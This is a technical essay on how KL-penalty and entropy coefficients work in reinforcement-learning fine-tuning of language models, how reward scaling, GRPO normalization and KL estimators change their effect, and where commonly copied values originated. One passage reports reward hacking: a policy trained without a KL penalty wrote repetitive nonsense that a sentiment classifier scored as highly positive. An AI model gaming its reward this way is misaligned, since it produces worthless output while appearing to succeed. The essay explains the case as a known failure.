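# Choosing KL and entropy coefficients in reward-based training, and the risks of constants reported without sweeps

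## The KL and entropy terms and what their weights do

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply it after the model has learned to write by imitating text, because imitation is a poor way to get answers that people prefer or that are correct. Maximising the score alone tends to damage the model. Many training setups therefore add two terms, a KL penalty that grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a frozen earlier copy, and an entropy bonus that rewards varied outputs. Each term has a weight, such as 0.05, that developers have to choose.

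### The loop and the objective

A training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A scoring function assigns the response a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters a little to make responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, π, because it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, usually the checkpoint from which training started.

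In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, trained a second network (the reward model) to predict their choices, and used its output as the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that the rest of the loop is the same in both cases.

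With both extra terms, the quantity that training tries to maximise, averaged over prompts, is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;+\; \alpha\,H(\pi).$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

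The KL divergence is zero when the policy and reference agree, and it becomes large when the policy puts much probability on responses that are very improbable under the reference. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so programs estimate the divergence from the responses they sample. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which applies the penalty to each token separately but gives the reward once, at the end of the response.

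The third term contains the entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\pi(y|x)$, which is zero when one response has all the probability and greatest when all responses are equally likely. The weights are the KL coefficient β and the entropy coefficient α, and either can be zero. Classical RLHF has no separate entropy term.

### Why the reward alone is not enough

If both weights are zero, the best policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or divides it among several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would still be optimal even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the policy had explored every possible response. They also argue that a full distribution is worth keeping even for tasks where collapse seems harmless, such as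 summarising a given document, because the distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty.

The policy begins to collapse well before it reaches the optimum. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a feedback loop in which raising the probability of successful tokens narrows the distribution, the narrower policy finds fewer new successes, and the next updates reinforce an even smaller set. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a project on writing database queries, gives an example. In a run with β = 0, entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and stayed low, after which accuracy stopped improving. With a small KL penalty early in training, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising past the point where the first run had stalled. This comparison covers one model on one task, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often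 it causes problems.

RLHF also uses the penalty because a reward model learns from text that an earlier model wrote, and its scores are unreliable on very different text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes a policy trained to continue passages from novels, with a classifier of product reviews supplying the reward for positive sentiment. Without a KL penalty, the policy continued three unrelated passages with the same string of nonsense, which ended in "easily easily easily!". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. The penalty plays a smaller role in RLVR partly because a program that checks answers is harder to exploit in this way.

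### The best policy for a given β

With α = 0 the objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it by rewriting the whole objective as one KL divergence. For a single prompt, leaving x out of the notation,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

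$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator is positive for every response the reference can produce, but it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Putting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

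Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*. This optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula by using a Lagrange multiplier and setting the derivative to zero. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and to the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

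A small example shows how much β matters. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A has reference probability 0.90 and reward 0, B has 0.09 and reward 1, and C has 0.01 and reward 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, e ≈ 2.72 and e² ≈ 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, and dividing each product by their sum, 1.219, gives the middle column of the table. At β = 0.2 the multipliers are 1, about 148 and about 22,000.

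| | Reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (reward 0) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| Probability of B (reward 1) | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of C (reward 2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Expected reward | 0.11 | 0.32 | 1.94 |
| KL from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

At β = 1 the policy still looks much like the reference. Cutting β to 0.2 makes C, which the reference would give once in a hundred tries, the normal response, and raises the divergence more than thirtyfold. This happens because a reward advantage of β multiplies the reference's odds between two responses by e, an advantage of 2β multiplies them by e², and so on. β therefore sets how much reward justifies moving a certain distance from the reference. Whether the move is good depends on the reward. The arithmetic is the same in either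 case, but β = 0.2 is an excellent setting if C really is the best answer and ruins the model if C is nonsense that happens to fool a reward model.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those with some probability under the reference. For any β above zero, every response that the reference can give keeps some probability, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes as proof that the penalty rules out collapse. This guarantee is weak because the remaining probability can be tiny. In the example, β = 0.05 leaves A with a probability of about 4 in 10 quadrillion, which sampling could not distinguish from zero in practice.

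The formula also describes an optimum that a real run may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate this optimum in their review-classifier task because they knew the reward function. After two million sampled continuations, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the best possible at the same KL, though more training closed most of the gap. Two runs with the same β but different lengths can therefore produce different policies, so β alone does not determine how far a model has moved.

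### Two terms that overlap

The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. Splitting the logarithm in its definition gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\,H(\pi) + \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y).$$

The first term on the right is an entropy bonus with weight β, and the second favours responses that are probable under the reference. A setup with β = 0.05 and α = 0 therefore has an entropy bonus with weight 0.05, regardless of the entropy value in its configuration file. Stiennon and colleagues used the KL term both as an entropy bonus to deter collapse and to keep the summaries close to those the reward model had seen.

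An entropy bonus alone lacks the second part. It is equivalent, up to a constant, to a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution, in which every response is equally likely. With β = 0 and α = 1, the objective for the same three responses does not depend on A having been the usual one, and the best policy gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. That policy is 2.8 nats from the original reference, compared with 0.12 nats under a KL penalty of the same weight.

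The uniform distribution is harmless when there are only three sensible responses, but in language it means drawing each token at random from the whole vocabulary, which produces noise. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, their policy still wrote gibberish, though it was more varied. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that a policy can also raise its total entropy by writing longer responses, so the paper's experiments divide the entropy by length.

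When both weights are positive, the same steps as before lead to a best policy proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\; e^{r(y)/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Adding α flattens the reference and softens the effect of the reward. In the example, β = 0.2 with α = 0.2 gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76, compared with 0.00, 0.06 and 0.94 without the entropy bonus. A β tuned without the bonus therefore has a different effect once the bonus is added.

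### The limit on each update

Training algorithms have their own restraint on policy changes, which is easy to confuse with the KL penalty. The standard algorithm for RLHF has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed for simulated robots and video games. PPO collects a batch of outputs from the current policy, estimates each action's advantage (how much better it turned out than expected), and updates the policy on the batch several times. During these updates, it tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability when the batch was collected. Once the ratio leaves a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, the objective gives no credit for further movement. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026)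 cautions that this clipping puts no hard limit on the ratio or the KL divergence.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), common in RLVR, keeps PPO's clipping but estimates the advantage differently. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers to a math problem are correct, those two get positive advantages and the other six get negative ones.

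Clipping compares the policy with its version from before the current batch's updates, so the comparison point moves after every batch. A token that starts at probability 0.10 and gains 20% in each of ten batches ends at 0.62, even though every update stayed within the clipping range. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference, so it would measure the whole change. With β = 0, clipping still keeps each update small, but the objective doesn't penalize the policy's cumulative drift from the reference.

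The notation is also confusing, because Schulman and colleagues used β for the weight on a different KL penalty, which they tested in PPO in place of clipping. Their penalty measures the distance between successive policies, with the two distributions in the opposite order, so their values of β don't indicate a suitable weight for a penalty against a reference model.

### Who picks the number

Their experiment does show what evidence for such a constant looks like. They trained with weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 on seven simulated robot tasks, using three seeds for each combination. A seed fixes a run's random choices, so repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the four weights scored 0.62, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.69. A set of runs like this, which varies one setting and reports the result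 for every value tried, is called a sweep. The weight of 0.3 did worse on average, and weights from 1 to 10 did about equally well, but without a figure for the spread between runs, we can't tell whether the gap between 0.71 and 0.72 is more than chance.

Papers on language models often report coefficients with less detail. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts, but where they state these values they give no results for others. A constant reported this way may be the best of twenty values tried, the first that did not crash, or a number taken from someone else's code. These origins give readers very different reasons to copy it. The same team also found that runs with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training instead of fixing it.

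The theory gives the best policy for each β but no way to choose β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers "limited guidance" on such choices. Schulman and colleagues thought it hard to find one value for their own penalty that works across problems, or even throughout a single run. Entropy weights seem to transfer no better. *Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the French company Mistral AI, describes two runs with the same coefficient. Entropy fell in the run on mathematics problems and rose out of control in the run on mathematics and code.

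In practice, whoever writes the configuration file chooses the KL coefficient β, and their choices differ. Lambert reports a fixed β of 0.05 in open-instruct, a public training codebase, and no KL penalty in many recipes for reasoning models. One of these is TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. He and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set it to zero. Before copying a coefficient, it helps to know who chose it and whether similar measurements supported the choice.

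## Why the same coefficient means different things in different training setups

A KL coefficient β that suits one training setup can be far too strong or too weak in another, because training programs scale the reward and estimate the divergence differently. In one arrangement, β has no average effect on the policy.

### The scale of the reward

In the formula for the best policy, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, take as the target that a correct program should reach, the reward and β appear only as the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward therefore changes the best policy exactly as halving β would. The objective gives the same result:

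$$2\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

The factor of 2 outside the brackets doubles the gradient but doesn't move the maximum. Optimizers such as Adam divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which removes most of the effect of the doubling.

β therefore has a unit, reward per nat. Suppose one program scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, while another scores them 1 and −1. The gap between right and wrong is twice as large in the second program, so β = 0.05 there has the effect of 0.025 in the first. The position of zero makes no difference, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies all the probabilities by the same factor, and rescaling them to sum to one removes it.

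Reward model scores have no standard spread, and some teams rescale or clip them before training the policy. A coefficient from an RLHF paper is hard to interpret for 0/1 rewards unless the paper gives the spread of its scores.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO rescales the reward automatically by subtracting the group's average reward and then dividing by the group's standard deviation σ. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the usual version, in which the KL term enters after this division and so keeps its original size.

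With 0/1 rewards, let p be the pass rate, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. In large groups σ approaches √(p(1−p)), and the expected gradient for the prompt is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\nabla p - \beta\,\nabla\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\nabla p - \beta\sigma\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is the gradient that training would follow without the division, with βσ in place of β. If β = 0.04 and the pass rate is 0.5, σ is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so the coefficient acts like 0.02 in raw reward units. At a pass rate of 0.02, σ is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, and the coefficient acts like 0.0056. The same β therefore gives the harder prompt a penalty less than a third as strong.

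These figures assume very large groups. In a group of G responses with k correct, the standard deviation is s = √((k/G)(1−k/G)). Averaged over the possible values of k, the reward term is ∇p × E[s]/(p(1−p)). For groups of eight, the effective β is therefore 0.04 divided by E[s]/(p(1−p)).

| Pass rate | σ in large groups | Effective β, large groups | Effective β, groups of 8 | Groups of 8 with identical rewards |
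|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.0056 | 0.016 | 85% |

The last column accounts for most of the difference. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO* that when all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no gradient. A KL term outside the advantage still pulls the policy toward the reference model on those prompts. With groups of 64, the effective β at a pass rate of 0.02 falls to 0.0068, so using larger groups weakens the penalty on hard prompts even if β stays the same.

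The effective coefficient also changes within a run. If a prompt's pass rate climbs from 0.02 through 0.5 to 0.98 as the policy learns to solve it, the effective β in large groups rises from 0.0056 to 0.02 and then falls back. Tasks in a mixed dataset have different pass rates, so their effective coefficients differ too.

Yao and colleagues describe GRPO's division by the reward standard deviation as a change of objective. For 0/1 rewards, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin √p for each prompt, where p is the pass rate, while plain policy-gradient training maximises p itself. Raising the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.12 adds 0.42 to GRPO's objective, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.20.

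Some programs subtract the KL penalty from the reward before the division. The standard deviation then includes differences in KL between responses as well as differences in correctness. Consider a group in which every answer is correct, so that response i scores 1 − βKᵢ, where Kᵢ is its estimated divergence. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\frac{(1-\beta K_i) - (1-\beta\bar K)}{\beta\,s_K} = -\frac{K_i - \bar K}{s_K},$$

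where K̄ and s_K are the average and standard deviation of the Kᵢ. β has cancelled. In such a group, coefficients of 0.01 and 1 produce the same advantages, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that programs add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Yao and colleagues predicted that mixing the penalty into the reward in this way would distort training, and they report a collapse in their experiments. Their own method computes the advantage from the checker's reward alone and adds the KL correction afterwards.

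### Summing or averaging over tokens

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens. Suppose the policy differs from the reference by 0.001 nats per token. A response of 100 tokens then accumulates 0.1 nats, and one of 10,000 tokens accumulates 10. If a program subtracts β times the sum from the reward, with β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.005 and 0.5. With 0/1 rewards, the second penalty is half the value of a correct answer. If the program subtracts β times the average per token instead, both penalties are 0.00005, and β would have to be 10,000 times larger to give the longer response the same penalty as the sum does.

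Response length doesn't affect the balance between the reward and KL terms when the program divides both by the same number. The GRPO formula that Yao and colleagues give sums the advantage term minus β times the KL estimate over all tokens, then divides by the response's length. Each token carries the response's full advantage, so the division weakens the reward and the penalty equally. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) divides by the total number of tokens in the batch, which also leaves the balance unchanged. The two schemes weight long responses differently relative to short ones, but neither changes what β means within a response.

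The cancellation fails if a program sums one term over tokens and averages the other, or if it averages the KL before combining it with a reward that applies once to the whole response. Moving from 500-token answers to 10,000-token reasoning would then change the effective coefficient twentyfold. Whether it rises or falls depends on which term the program averages, so readers can't work out the direction if a paper's description gives only "per-token KL".

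### Learning rate, run length and resets

At the start of a run, when the policy equals the reference, the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the penalty's gradient is zero for every β. The penalty begins to affect updates only as the policy moves away from the reference.

A simplified model shows how long this takes. Let d be the distance the policy has moved, and suppose the reward rises by g per unit of distance while the KL equals d²/2. An update with learning rate η changes d by η(g − βd). After t small updates,

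$$d = \frac{g}{\beta}\left(1 - e^{-\eta\beta t}\right).$$

When ηβt is much smaller than 1, the distance the policy moves, d, is close to ηgt, which does not depend on β. At ηt = 5, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 reduces the movement by only a fifth, from 4.9g to 3.9g. At ηt = 100, the same increase reduces it from 63g to 10g. A language model has billions of parameters and a messier reward, but the gradient of its KL penalty also starts at zero. A team could therefore conclude from a short run at a low learning rate that β hardly matters, when the same coefficient could dominate a run twenty times longer.

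Resets work in the other direction. Some programs replace the reference with the current policy at intervals, after which the divergence starts again from zero. If training reaches the best policy before each reset, the first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), the second round does so again, and after n rounds the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{n r(y)/\beta}.$$

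This is the best policy for a coefficient of β/n with no resets. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, five rounds at β = 1 would end at the policy for β = 0.2, which gives the rare response C with probability 0.94. Shah and colleagues credit Bartoldson and colleagues (2025) with observing that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with a penalty and training without one. One reason may be that, whatever the value of β, the effective coefficient β/n becomes small after enough resets.

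### Three estimates of the divergence

Programs usually estimate the KL with one of three formulas that John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described in a blog post. For a response or token that the policy has just sampled, they are

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

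The average of k1 over the policy's samples is the KL divergence by definition, but single values vary widely and can be negative. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This term averages zero, so k3 has the same average as k1. It also generally offsets part of k1's variation and ensures that k3 is never negative. The average of k2 is not exactly the KL divergence, but the error is small when the two models are close.

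Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, A and B, with probability 0.5 each, and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL divergence is 0.144 nats. The last two columns of the table show the average gradient each estimate produces with respect to the log-odds of A, depending on where the program puts the estimate. The correct gradient is 0.275. Because it is positive, minimizing the penalty makes A less likely, which brings the policy closer to the reference.

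| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.275 |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 | 0.250 | 0.025 |

k3 looks like the best choice if the aim is to report the divergence on a chart. Training needs the gradient, and there the ranking is different.

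### In the reward or in the loss

A training program can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, where it is a plain number that lowers a sampled response's reward, or add it to the loss, the function the program minimises by automatic differentiation, and differentiate it directly. PPO for RLHF traditionally does the first, and GRPO made the second popular.

The two placements give different gradients because the policy affects the average KL in two ways. It determines the value of the estimate for each response, and it determines how often each response occurs. Writing k for any of the estimates, the full gradient is

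$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

Differentiating the estimate in the loss produces only the first term, and putting it in the reward produces only the second. Whether the missing term matters depends on the formula.

For k1 in the loss, everything is missing. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of log(π/π_ref) is just the gradient of log π, and its average over the policy's samples is

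$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

With k1 in the loss, changing the reference model does not change the updates. For a single sample, k1 turns the update A∇log π, where A is the advantage, into (A − β)∇log π. The added term pushes down every sampled token by the same amount, and these pushes cancel on average, so β controls only the amount of noise in the updates. k1 is correct in the reward because the term missing there is the same one that averages to zero.

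k2 in the loss gives the right gradient for a single draw, despite its slightly wrong value. k3 in the loss gives the gradient of a different quantity, KL(π_ref‖π), with the two models in the opposite order. (Papers disagree about which order to call "reverse".) Tang and Munos give the best policy under this opposite penalty as

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the three-response example at β = 1, the intended penalty leaves the rare, high-reward response C with a probability of 0.06. The opposite penalty raises it to 0.47. At β = 0.2, the common response A, which has zero reward, nearly vanishes under the intended penalty but keeps a probability of 0.09 under the opposite one. The opposite penalty mostly charges the policy for abandoning responses that the reference gives often, and charges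 little for taking up new ones. When the policy is still close to the reference, the two penalties nearly agree.

k3 in the reward is more dangerous. Suppose the policy's probability for token A has fallen to 0.1 while the reference gives it 0.5. k3 is then 2.39 for A and 0.14 for B. Each time the policy samples A it receives the larger penalty, and so it makes A rarer still, which moves it further from the reference. Its average gradient is 0.20, where the correct value is −0.20. The size is about right and the sign is wrong.

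In a language model, each token affects which tokens come later, so a first word that leads the policy into unusual text should be penalized for some of the divergence that follows. The correct gradient weights each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. A separate loss at every token uses only that token's own log-ratio, so even k2 gives only part of the gradient for a whole response. Yao and colleagues add the missing later terms to GRPO. In their main large-model setting on mathematics, this improved the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, and it kept entropy higher and drift lower than the usual penalty in the loss.

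### Training with each combination

Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They tried k1 and k3 in both positions and β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and five responses per prompt. They computed each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from its own reward, and did not divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does. They made one update per batch, so the responses always came from the current policy.

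| Estimate and position | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward | stable | stable |
| k1 in loss | unstable at 0.3 and 1, according to the text | unstable at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in reward | partial or complete collapse at every β | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in loss | stable | stable |

The paper is inconsistent about Qwen with k1 in the loss. In the text, Shah and colleagues call the runs at 0.05 and 0.1 stable and compare them to training with no penalty, but the caption to the training curves lists 0.1 and 1 as the unstable values. The text is probably right, since it discusses the stable runs explicitly, but anyone who needs the answer for 0.1 can check the curves. For Llama, a run at 0.05 was unstable while one at 0.1 was not, although the larger coefficient adds more noise. This is likely due to chance and doesn't show that 0.1 is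 a good setting for Llama. When the team made four updates per batch, so that later updates used slightly outdated responses, Qwen collapsed at every β with k1 in the loss but stayed stable with k1 in the reward.

The two stable arrangements scored similarly during training but differed in the final tests. Shah and colleagues tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. At β = 0.05, Qwen with k1 in the reward scored on average 6.21% higher on mathematics and 19.06% higher on science than Qwen with k3 in the loss. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. These gains are relative, so a rise from 50% to 53% correct would count as 6%. Results at β = 0.1 followed the same pattern.

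This comparison fixes β, but the same β can restrain the policy more in one arrangement than in the other. Lower values of β gave better scores in both arrangements, so k1 in the reward could have done better partly because it restrained the policy less. The team found that k3 in the loss kept KL(π_ref‖π) lower, as expected of a term that minimises it, but they did not think this explained the difference in scores. Comparing runs at equal divergence would help show whether weaker restraint explains the difference. Tang and Munos plotted reward against divergence for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MATH at β = 0.001, and found similar curves for k3 in the loss and for a correct gradient. But they measured training reward, on which Shah and colleagues also saw little difference.

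A further experiment better supports the argument about gradients. Adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the full gradient, so k3 should work when used this way. Shah and colleagues tested this by training Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1. Although k3 had made training collapse when it was only in the reward, using it in both places beat using it in the loss alone and did best of all the arrangements on the science questions.

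When the team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without any penalty did better than any run with a penalty at β = 0.1.

The result was different in asynchronous training, where one set of machines generates responses while another updates the policy, so the responses come from older versions of the model. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used β = 0.005, a tenth of the smallest positive value in the main experiments, and trained for up to 400 steps on responses that could be many updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, and also with either k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. It was stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and Qwen2.5-7B again scored higher in the final tests with k1 in the reward.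 Only the experiments support this result, because none of the four arrangements gives a correct gradient when the responses are out of date.

Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward as a default. Their experiments support that for the advantages they used, which are not divided by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, and there the same placement causes β to cancel, as described above, and leads to the collapse that Yao and colleagues report. Shah and colleagues did not test this combination in their main experiments.

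### Wrong gradients in public code

Tang and Munos warn that differentiating a KL estimate in the loss may have affected several public projects. They name TRL and Open Instruct, two widely used training libraries, and find the same design in the published pseudocode for GRPO and in later work that borrowed from it. Readers therefore need the code version and settings to interpret the β of 0.05 that Lambert reports for open-instruct.

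In a small test by Tang and Munos with 100 possible responses, putting k1 in the loss let the divergence from the reference rise when it should have fallen, as expected from pure noise. Putting k3 in the loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than a correct gradient did. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, which started out large. With k3 in the loss for each token, the divergence barely improved. A correct gradient for each token reduced it, and gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced it faster. In ordinary reward training with a strong penalty, the policy stays near the reference and the error can go unnoticed. Tang and Munos speculate that the error could matter more in long reasoning runs, where the policy moves further.

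According to their account, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the design of KL-regularized policy gradient algorithms for LLM reasoning*, also noticed that k3 in the loss reverses the order of the two models. They discussed this as one possible design, whereas Tang and Munos call it a bug. Either way, the two penalties have different best policies, so a developer who fixes the gradient and keeps the old β has changed the strength of the penalty and may need to tune β again. For responses sampled from an older version of the model, Shah and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues with showing that a KL term in the loss can have the right gradient for each token if the program weights it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled.

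These differences are easy to miss in library settings. Shah and colleagues list two settings each for veRL and SkyRL that put k1 in the reward, one for the placement of the KL term and one for its estimate. In OpenRLHF, the user selects k1 and leaves the separate KL loss option off. Someone who copies only the coefficient can end up with a different penalty, even in the same library.

### What has to accompany a coefficient

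A reader who wants to reuse a β needs to know:

- the reward for a correct and an incorrect answer, or the spread of the reward model's scores, and any rescaling or clipping;
- whether the program divides advantages by a standard deviation, whether the KL enters before or after that division, and the group size and typical pass rates;
- whether the program sums or averages each term over tokens, and how long the responses are;
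- which estimate of the KL the program uses, whether it is in the reward or the loss, and the version of the code;
- the learning rate, the optimizer, the number of updates, the number of updates per batch, and how old the responses can be;
- which model serves as the reference, and how often the program resets it;
- the entropy coefficient;
- the divergence the policy reached, in nats per response and measured against the original checkpoint.

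The measured KL divergence from the starting checkpoint is the most useful check on whether a copied coefficient has the same effect in a new setup. If a team copies β = 0.04 from a run that ended at 5 nats and its own run ends at 60, the coefficient had a different effect, even if all the other settings appear to match.

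## Where the commonly used KL coefficients came from

Researchers who need a KL coefficient usually start from a published one. The common values, mainly 0.05, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.001, come from a few papers. Some of the teams compared several values, while others reported only the one they used.

### The RLHF values of 2020 to 2023

Stiennon and colleagues trained their final summarization models with β = 0.05 and subtracted the penalty from the reward. They had tried other values with an earlier reward model. Three of those runs started from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model and used coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05. Their final KL divergences from that model were 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, respectively. Halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the divergence fivefold, whereas the simplified model in the previous section predicts a fourfold increase for a fully trained policy.

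The team also trained policies at a range of KL coefficients and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse. This is evidence about β, but only for the earlier reward model. The team reports a β of 0.05 for the final runs without giving a reason.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) were more candid in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, a follow-up project at OpenAI on summarizing whole novels. They write that they generally chose the coefficient "in an ad-hoc way" to reach a KL range they considered reasonable. They used 0.02 for most runs and had tried 0.01 and 0.03 earlier in the project. Their description gives neither the range nor the results at the three values. They chose the learning rate more systematically, with a sweep for each model size, although the sweep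 for the largest model was very rough. They tuned that model little because of the computing cost, and they list the limited tuning as one possible reason the last stage of their training failed to improve it.

Choosing β to reach a certain divergence is sensible, but the range of divergence still needs justification, and readers can't check a judgment that it is "reasonable".

OpenAI used 0.02 again for InstructGPT (2022), a set of models trained to follow users' instructions, and this time published a sweep. The same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used 0.001, a coefficient twenty times smaller, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They remarked that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". In an appendix they credit hyperparameter scans for the training settings, but their discussion of the penalty cites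 no comparison between coefficients.

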